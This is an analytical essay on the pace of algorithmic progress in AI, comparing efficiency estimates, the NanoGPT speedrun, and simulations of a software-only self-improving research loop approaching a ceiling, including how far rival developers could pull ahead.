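Progress didn't necessarily double in speed between the two studies. The older one covered only pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect everything developers do to a model afterwards. Scores can also rise because developers train for the tests. Outsiders also mostly have to guess how much computation went into training closed models. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that they generally overestimate the amount for Claude. If they overestimate every model by the same factor, the annual rate of improvement stays the same. If that factor has grown over time, software has improved faster than sixfold a year.

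*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a much higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient software with a lot of computation, so later models could easily match them with less. The commenter expected the estimate to fall to roughly the earlier ones if those two models were removed. Distillation may also inflate the figure, because the computation used to train the larger model isn't counted.

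### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In a December 2026 note, Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. A rough calculation supports him. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, so a Claude model just under 10^26 used less than five times as much compute. If software improved sixfold a year over the four years in between, it became about 1,300 times more efficient. Software would then account for 3.1 of the 3.8 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

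But Anthropic also kept adding chips for experiments during this period, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His note is good evidence that software can make models more capable without much larger training runs, but much weaker evidence that progress would have been as fast with a fixed stock of chips.

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so this isn't a sevenfold acceleration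 in software.

OpenAI's measures of ability did not speed up to the same extent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic has seen the reverse. Its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capabilities index. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. It also takes computation, so the rise isn't all a gain in efficiency, but an estimate based only on pretraining would leave out the whole rise.

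### Running a model

The price of getting a given result from a model has fallen faster than the computation needed for training, by most estimates. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of what developers charge for a given benchmark score. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that prices had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. In 2026, Emberson and Roodman put the average at 13-fold a year across benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and science.

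A lower price can come from better software, cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach's team looked at open models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Competition between these companies keeps prices close to cost, so changes in margin matter less. The team then divided out the falling price of hardware and estimated that software made running a model about three times as efficient each year.

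Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year. Together with a threefold gain from software, that explains a 4.5-fold annual fall in price. An observed fall of 5- to 10-fold leaves a factor of 1.1 to 2.2 unexplained, and one of 13-fold leaves 2.9. Competition and better ways of serving many users at once probably each explain some of this. Serving improvements count as software, so the threefold estimate may be too low. This breakdown is rough because the studies cover different models and benchmarks.

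A laboratory with fixed chips would keep only the threefold gain. Even that gain depends on how well benchmarks measure ability, because a small model that matches an older, larger one on a mathematics test may still know less or do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### Which savings can happen again

Much of the threefold gain comes from making models smaller or making them use less compute per token, and some of these methods reach their limits sooner than others.

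Quantisation, the switch to lower-precision numbers, has little room left for further gains, because 4-bit numbers can shrink by at most a factor of four before reaching the one-bit limit.

DeepSeek's V3, a sparse (mixture-of-experts) model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about one in 18. Another 18-fold reduction would leave about 2 billion active. Developers could instead keep the number of active parameters constant and increase the total, but every parameter has to be stored in memory, and a fixed stock of chips has a limited amount.

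Distillation is the most repeatable of the three, because developers can distil each better large model into a better small one. Further gains therefore depend on better large models, which in a software-only loop would have to be trained on the same chips.

Developers also make models cheaper to run by training a smaller network on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Patel and Han write that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal for training computation alone. Under the corrected formula, matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size would take 30% more training computation. A model a quarter of its size would need 21 times as much text and five times the computation, and one less than about 15% of its size could never match that loss, no matter how much text it was trained on. The quarter-size model's ratio of text to parameters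 is 84 times Chinchilla's, so if the formula holds for the leading models, this method can yield little further improvement.

### A contest with fixed chips

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer than any other record of efficiency gains to the conditions of a software-only loop. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The chips and the target stay the same, so every gain comes from software.

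In May 2024, the starting code took 45 minutes. By December, contestants had cut this to 214 seconds, nearly 13 times faster. The starting code was an ordinary reproduction of GPT-2, so many known improvements had yet to be applied, but contestants also found new ones. One was Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

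Then progress slowed. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the 29 improvements that took the record from 214.2 seconds to 132.2. The first three, in January 2025, cut the time by 16%. Only four of the 29 saved more than 3%, and some saved just 0.2%. The changes had become small, such as dropping a single layer or updating some parameters only on every other step. This stretch alone would have suggested that the record could not fall much further.

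Further records brought the training time down to 39.9 seconds, and on 28 October 2026 Brunborg reported 6.7 seconds. He had given the model hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. Looking up what usually follows a given run is an old way to predict text that takes very little compute, and it means the network doesn't have to learn the same regularities. This idea made training six times as fast, a larger speedup than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined.

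The speedrun became about 400 times faster in 29 months. Part of that gain came from keeping the chips busier and using lower precision, and both have firm limits. The runs are also tiny. Even at full speed, eight H100s perform only about 5 × 10^16 operations in 6.7 seconds, and a training run of 10^26 operations uses two billion times as many. N-gram hints probably help a small model much more than a large one, which has room to memorise common phrases anyway. The contest rewards low loss on web text, so a trick that helps there needn't make a model better at research.

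### What AI agents contribute

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested agents on a variant of the contest in which they improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the parameters. Across 153 runs, 18 AI models worked on the problem without help. Scores are measured in training steps, and the published percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600.

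| AI model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in its first day, then took more than a week to close the same amount again. None of the agents beat the human record, but several of these models are already out of date. The models also differ widely, even though they were released only a few months apart.

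OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Work on serving code makes inference more efficient, so agents were weakest at one of the things a software-only loop would need most.

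Agents also consume a lot of computation. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. If the stock of chips were fixed, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments.

People disagree about how much AI has sped up progress itself, as distinct from completing individual tasks. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. In one model he uses, the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation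 to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast, so a laboratory that couldn't buy more chips would get only the smaller gain.

### From the record to the ceiling

| What researchers measured | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, matching AlexNet | 2012 to 2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Pretraining of language models, fitted trend | 2012 to 2023 | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
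| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 2012 to 2023 | about 2,200 times | 2 times |
| Training, matching scores on many benchmarks | published 2025 | – | 6 times |
| Training, catching up with earlier models | 2023 to 2025 | – | 16 to 60 times |
| Training time in the NanoGPT speedrun | 2024 to 2026 | about 400 times | 12 times |
| Running open models | published 2025 | – | 3 times |

The training figures cover different abilities and different stages of training, so they don't establish that progress has accelerated or that the ceiling is far away. Even a constant rate could mean that improvements were getting harder to find, because developers spent vastly more on research in 2025 than in 2012. The figures are also too uncertain to rule out a considerable slowdown. Serious estimates of the annual rate include both twofold and sixfold, and the higher rate produces 2.6 times as many orders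 of magnitude of improvement over the same period.

The firmest results are downward gains, which are reductions in the computation needed to reach a fixed ability. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction, and the speedrun reached a 400-fold one, or 1.6 and 2.6 orders of magnitude. The 22,000-fold figure comes from a fitted curve, and nobody has trained a 2023 model with 22,000 times less computation than its 2012 equivalent needed. Forethought estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude remain, but that range is for upward gains, which are increases in ability from the same computation. Measured in orders of magnitude, it is several times larger than any downward gain observed directly.

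Companies could measure upward gains themselves, as Davidson (2026) illustrates with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it estimates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. Some of that gain may come from the larger budget, so the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at a fixed budget is a factor of 2.5.

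Davidson guesses that companies already make the first calculation, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from it. He thinks the bias is small when companies repeat the calculation every few months, because budgets grow little in between. He asks them to publish the data. Even a long series of such figures would cover only improvements that researchers have already found.

The trends in the table show only how much room for improvement there used to be, not how much is left. At sixfold a year, software gains about 0.8 orders of magnitude whether the ceiling is three orders of magnitude away or twelve, until something begins to slow it down. When the speedrun stood at 214 seconds, at least another 32-fold improvement was possible, but the run of tiny gains that followed didn't reveal this.

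The speedrun's target limits further gains of this kind. After another 400-fold improvement, the eight chips would have to train a language model from scratch in 17 milliseconds. Contestants could instead have used their gains to train the best possible model in the original 45 minutes, but the record doesn't show how good that model would be.

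## How a self-improving research loop slows near the ceiling

Past gains can't show how much room is left, so anyone modelling a software-only loop has to assume a distance to the ceiling and a rule for how progress slows on the way there. In an older model, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, efficiency growth falls towards zero as software approaches a maximum, whose default range comes from an internal poll. That part of the model leaves out the feedback from better software to faster research. Forethought's simulation includes it, and Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the ceiling at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in order to run the simulation.

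### The doubling-time rule

The simulation starts when AI can do all of a developer's research, and it assumes that nobody then pauses the work to check that it is safe. Leaving out some constants, three relations drive it:

$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta} \qquad\quad R = L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha} \qquad\quad L \propto S$$

S is the level of software and Ṡ is how fast it improves. R is the research input, which combines labour (L) and computation for experiments (C), with α as the weight of labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The last relation represents the feedback loop, in which labour grows in proportion to software because the researchers are AI systems.

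With C fixed, substituting the second and third relations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \text{constant} \times S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λα − β. The time T needed for one doubling changes by the inverse of that:

$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T} = 2^{\,\beta-\lambda\alpha} = 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad p = \lambda\alpha, \quad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

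Here p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the number of researchers suddenly doubled. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, so β is 0.25. When software doubles, the doubled workforce makes progress 23% faster, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which makes it 16% slower. Overall, progress becomes 3.5% faster, so the next doubling comes slightly sooner.

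If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much cumulative effort as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time between doublings stays the same. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster and progress slows.

The formula for R also assumes that labour can make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* shows that if it can't, progress keeps accelerating only when β is negative, and a negative β would mean that a fixed team of people could cause an intelligence explosion too.

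### Estimating r

Forethought starts from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then makes five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training and better tools add further gains | 4 |
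| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger stocks of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The adjustments first nearly triple the measured value, then bring it below its starting point. Some are based on data. To adjust for the fixed stock of hardware, Davidson and Houlden compare two estimates of progress in image recognition, one with a doubling time of 9 months and another, measured at a fixed level of ability, with a doubling time of 16 months. Other adjustments are mostly judgement, such as the factor of 1.45 for post-training. To reflect the uncertainty, they allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that it is above 1.

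The last adjustment depends on how far away the ceiling is. It assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from the limit and that r falls evenly on the way there, by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude of progress before full automation would then lower r by about 0.5. If the ceiling were only five orders of magnitude away, the same progress would lower r by about 1.0, to around 0.7, and the loop would slow from its first day. The simulation leaves out this link because it draws r and the distance to the ceiling from separate ranges.

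Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, cite newer estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). These estimates, by Ho and Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1. The data also come from years when computation was growing quickly, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out post-training, so the true value could be higher.

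### Adding the ceiling

Under the formula, if r stays constant and above 1, software improves without limit in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r after every doubling and choose that amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. After half the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, r is half its starting value.

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the way to the ceiling. That is 17% of the way for a starting value of 1.2, 58% for 2.4, and 72% for 3.6, the top of the range.

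Forethought measures its results in "years of progress", counting each order of magnitude of effective compute as one year because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. It assumes that software produced half of that progress and that software doubles every three months. One year of overall progress then equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, so a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away is 88 doublings away.

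Davidson and Houlden treat eight doublings of software as a tenfold gain in training efficiency, although eight doublings would normally be a factor of 256. The difference arises mainly because they measure software in equivalent copies of the AI, and think that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of copies. On that basis, a tenfold gain would be 6.6 doublings, so their assumptions are inconsistent by about a fifth.

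For the simulation's starting speed, Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. They chose a lower median partly because earlier, weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements.

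With every setting at its median, software efficiency at first doubles every 11 days. Progress peaks within five months at 10.7 times its recent pace, so nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress. After 29 months, software has improved about a millionfold, and progress is slower than it was before AI took over the research.

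The loop gets halfway to the ceiling in 19 months but needs 83 years to get three quarters of the way. The median loop effectively stops four or five orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

The position of the ceiling therefore matters much less if r starts low. The next table shows how many years of progress the first year brings, with the initial speed-up at 8 and p at 0.3:

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 | 16 |
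|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

In the first row, changing the ceiling by a factor of ten billion barely changes the result. In the last row, the loop covers over 90% of the distance to the ceiling within the year, so the ceiling largely determines the result.

The same rule weakens a calculation by Chan and colleagues. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill, they work out that progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months of full automation if r stayed constant. But if r fell evenly to zero at a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would peak at only 4.6 times its starting pace. A tenfold speed-up would need a ceiling nearly 17 orders of magnitude away. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption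 that extra researchers get in each other's way.

### What the simulation predicts

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure, so the main estimates are about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

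Davidson also reran the simulation with the higher limit he had considered on LessWrong, 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year barely changed, since that much progress takes three orders of magnitude, which is below even the lowest ceiling in the range. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of fitting 15 years into four months rose from about zero to about 10%. A higher ceiling mostly affects the extreme outcomes, which also need a high r.

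In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But Forethought also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling in this variant, to allow for the earlier starting point, and suspects that these changes explain the rise.

Training time could also slow the loop. At the median's peak, software doubles about every nine days, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In a third variant, Davidson and Houlden assume that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training whenever progress speeds up. This slows the acceleration, but it also softens the later slowdown, because training can then take longer again. The results change by only a point or two.

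Ord doubts that the time for each cycle of the loop can keep shrinking. Rewriting the tools around a model may take seconds, but he thinks such quick improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. If each cycle takes some minimum time and improves AI by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential, at a fast but steady rate. Ord therefore expects the pace to climb while AI takes over the work, hold steady for a while at machine speed, and then fall as AI approaches some ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace starts falling as soon as it peaks, without holding steady first.

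### A loop driven by research judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published another simulation, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Davidson and Houlden's simulation converts every improvement into extra copies of a researcher, while this one concentrates on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, so better coding helps less and less, but better judgement makes each experiment more valuable.

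In the model, a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher. The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median, which puts the AI three such steps above the median. If each step multiplies the value of an experiment by 3.7, the AI gets about 50 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher does.

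The condition for acceleration resembles the one for r. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Improved taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last if m is greater than β, which again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before.

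That 38% is lower than Davidson and Houlden's 58%, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because the AI Futures figure leaves out gains from better coding. The full model also lets the stock of chips grow, so a loop that would otherwise stall can carry on. Lifland's settings give a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in less than three.

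In the AI Futures Project's model, too, progress flattens as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The project leaves these limits out when it works out whether progress accelerates, because they usually make little difference to how soon AI becomes superintelligent. This is partly because it defines superintelligence as about twice as far above the best people as those people are above an ordinary professional, and AI could reach that level long before a distant ceiling slowed it much. The model is therefore better suited to estimating how soon AI will surpass people than how far it could go. Three months after publishing the model, the project had moved to shorter timelines for AI surpassing people.

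### If r doesn't fall evenly

Davidson and Houlden chose an even decline in r for simplicity, and warn that it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, perhaps because the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the available chips. Or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. The effect of each is easy to calculate with a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away and the other settings at their medians:

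| Path of r | Progress in the first year | Time to get halfway | Time to get three quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from 1.2 to 0 | 4.4 years' worth | 19 months | 83 years |
| Stays at 1.2 until the last order of magnitude | all 11 years' worth | 9 months | 10 months |
| Drops to 0.3 after two orders of magnitude | 2.8 years' worth | over 20,000 years | effectively never |

If r holds at 1.2 until the last order of magnitude before the ceiling, progress keeps accelerating and is by then 16 times as fast as at the start. Even if r then falls to zero, the loop covers that last order of magnitude in about a week, and the whole distance takes less than 11 months. The laboratory barely notices a slowdown before it reaches the ceiling. If r instead declines evenly, progress slows for decades and never brings the laboratory close to the ceiling.

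The choice between these two paths affects the first year more than raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude does at the same starting r. Yet Forethought's paper gives a long list of estimates for the ceiling and discusses the path only briefly in an appendix.

The familiar S-curve implies the late slowdown. Ord gives the standard equation for growth towards a limit K:

$$\dot A = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

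A is the AI's capability, k is its initial growth rate, and K is the ceiling. When A is a tenth of K, it is still growing at 90% of its initial rate, so nearly all the slowing happens within the last factor of ten. Ord suggests a similar term for faster-than-exponential growth. Two common ways of modelling a ceiling therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how long a loop spends approaching it.

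The slowdown may come earlier than the S-curve implies. In most fields, returns to research diminish faster than they have in software, and Davidson and Houlden think software may become more like those fields as it matures. The remaining gains would also come from many sources, such as better data, learning rules and coordination. These would probably run out at different times, which would lower r gradually.

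Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun doesn't follow a smooth path. An estimate of r based on the 29 small improvements from 2025 onward would have been low, but a single later idea made training six times as fast. A real loop might also go through long stretches of poor returns broken by large jumps. A steady decline could be about right on average and still predict any particular year poorly.

Returns could also collapse because one approach has reached its limit while others could still improve. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best possible program using the same computation, and that AI may lack the data to learn some skills. A system could also become so large and complicated that it is too difficult to improve further, even though it is far from optimal. In the table's last case, software would improve by only about 3.5 orders of magnitude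 in ten years, with nearly all of that in the first year. Observers could easily conclude that it had reached the ceiling when more than seven orders of magnitude of improvement were still possible.

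## Whether rivals end up level at the ceiling

If every developer faces the same ceiling, a lead in software can't last forever. The first developer to reach the ceiling can't make its software any more efficient, while those behind keep improving until they reach it too. After that, developers differ only in how many chips they have, so those with equal stocks are level. But the lead can become very large before anyone reaches the ceiling, and the leader may be able to use it to gain a lasting advantage.

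### Two developers with equal chips

Suppose two developers own the same number of chips, and the second starts its software-only loop three months after the first. The second copies nothing from the first, but it finds equally good software at the same pace. The gap between them is then whatever the leader has gained in the last three months:

$$G(t) = x(t) - x(t-\tau)$$

Here x is the leader's gain in orders of magnitude of effective compute, t is the time since it started, and τ is the lag. The gap widens while progress accelerates and shrinks once progress slows. Just before the loop begins, three months of software progress adds only about 0.1 orders of magnitude.

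The table uses Davidson and Houlden's median settings and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. Returns to software research fall evenly all the way to the ceiling in one case and hold steady until the last order of magnitude in the other.

| Months after the leader starts | Returns fall evenly: leader's gain | Gap | Returns hold: leader's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
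| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 10.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 11 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 11 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 11 | 0 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 11 | 0 |

If returns fall evenly, the gap peaks after about six months at 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 20-fold. After two years, the developers are nearly level, although both are only about halfway to the ceiling. They can draw level without reaching it because both slow down.

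If returns hold, the leader reaches the ceiling after ten and a half months with six million times the rival's effective compute, but that lead is gone three months later. At the pace of recent years, a lead that large would have taken nearly seven years to build.

A faster climb makes the inequality shorter but more extreme. The leader reaches every level of software three months before the rival, so if both complete the climb, the average gap multiplied by its duration is always 11 × 3 = 33. With a steady climb lasting three years, the gap is at most about 0.9 orders of magnitude, but it takes 39 months to close. With a six-month climb, the gap peaks at 5.5 orders of magnitude and closes after nine months. If the climb takes only one month, the leader finishes two months before the rival starts, so the gap reaches the full 11 orders of magnitude and closes four months after the leader began.

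### The lags of late 2026

A rival could realistically trail the leader by three months. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) write in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. By December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag depends on the skill, and for cybersecurity Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

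The leading companies are closer together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. By Epoch AI's figures, the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level.

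The next table gives the largest gap, in orders of magnitude, for several lags:

| Rival's lag | Returns fall evenly | Returns hold until the last order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| 7 months | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| 12 months | 4.4 | 11 |

Anthropic's lead in November lasted about a week. A lag that short never produces a gap of more than 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 16-fold, even with a late slowdown. But public releases may be a poor guide to the lag between companies' best internal models, which a software-only loop would run on and which may be unreleased. Rivals catch up partly by studying and imitating released models, sometimes through distillation, so the lag could grow if the leader stopped releasing its best ones. Leaks, theft or departing staff could shorten it.

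### Twice the chips on one side

In the formula behind Davidson and Houlden's simulation, doubling the chips doubles both the number of AI researchers and the computation for experiments. Doubling the researchers alone makes progress 1.23 times as fast. If experiments count for as much as researchers, doubling both makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

If the leader has twice the rival's chips and returns hold until the last order of magnitude, the leader's advantage peaks at 9.1 orders of magnitude instead of 6.8. The rival takes 16 months to reach the ceiling on software, getting there 19 months after the leader began. From then on it is 0.3 orders of magnitude behind, because it has half as many chips.

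If the late starter has the larger stock of chips, it overtakes in just under nine months and reaches the ceiling 18 days before the developer that started first. A developer with twice the chips catches up in about 2.9 times the length of its lag, unless the smaller developer reaches the ceiling before then. The smaller developer's head start therefore gets it to the ceiling first only if the climb is short.

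A chip advantage matters for longer when progress slows early. If returns fall evenly, a leader with twice the chips is still ahead by about 1.0 orders of magnitude after three years, compared with 0.1 when both developers have the same number of chips. The smaller developer moves along the same flattening curve, but more slowly.

### Whether a lead in computation matters

At the ceiling, a developer with more chips still has more effective compute. How much this helps depends on the returns to scale. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even a rapidly growing advantage in computation would eventually make little difference.

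They compare the leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and software becomes 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit from this. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year. The model's loss depends on its effective training compute, C:

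$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

On these figures, the gap in loss grows for 3.3 years and peaks at 0.20. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20. By then the leader would be spending 100 billion times as much as its rival, a sum roughly equal to the annual output of the world economy, so the spending trend must end sooner. Gundlach and colleagues find that ending it early changes the gap very little. The peak is more sensitive to the scaling law. Under the flatter law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, it comes after about ten years.

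Catching up is faster for someone who only wants to run a model. If running costs fall tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can afford a model ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much computation to train compute-optimally. Further savings on inference give the user access to still better models, until the user can afford the best one available.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had shrunk quickly. They had no good figures for training budgets, so they used the number of parameters as a proxy. By that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the result inconclusive.

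It is also hard to know how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the judge needs about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after 20. Even 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, though people are much worse judges. The paper also says that a tiny difference in overall loss could hide a large difference in a particular skill, such as arithmetic, and that competition could magnify small differences.

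Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, later showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. The meek developer eventually catches up on a score with a maximum, such as a percentage, because the leader can't go past it, but the gap may persist on a score that can rise forever. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. Their success rates on a single step, 99% and 99.9%, look almost the same, but the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and the second 693. A user who checks every step would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to hand over long projects could give the second model projects ten times as long with the same chance of success.

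In the meek-model example, the leader's growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude, is always about 1.9 times the rival's. On a measure that rises by one point whenever the number of orders of magnitude doubles, which is growth in proportion to log log C, the gap would therefore settle at about one point. Among measures that rise smoothly forever, the gap closes on those that grow more slowly than this and persists on the rest.

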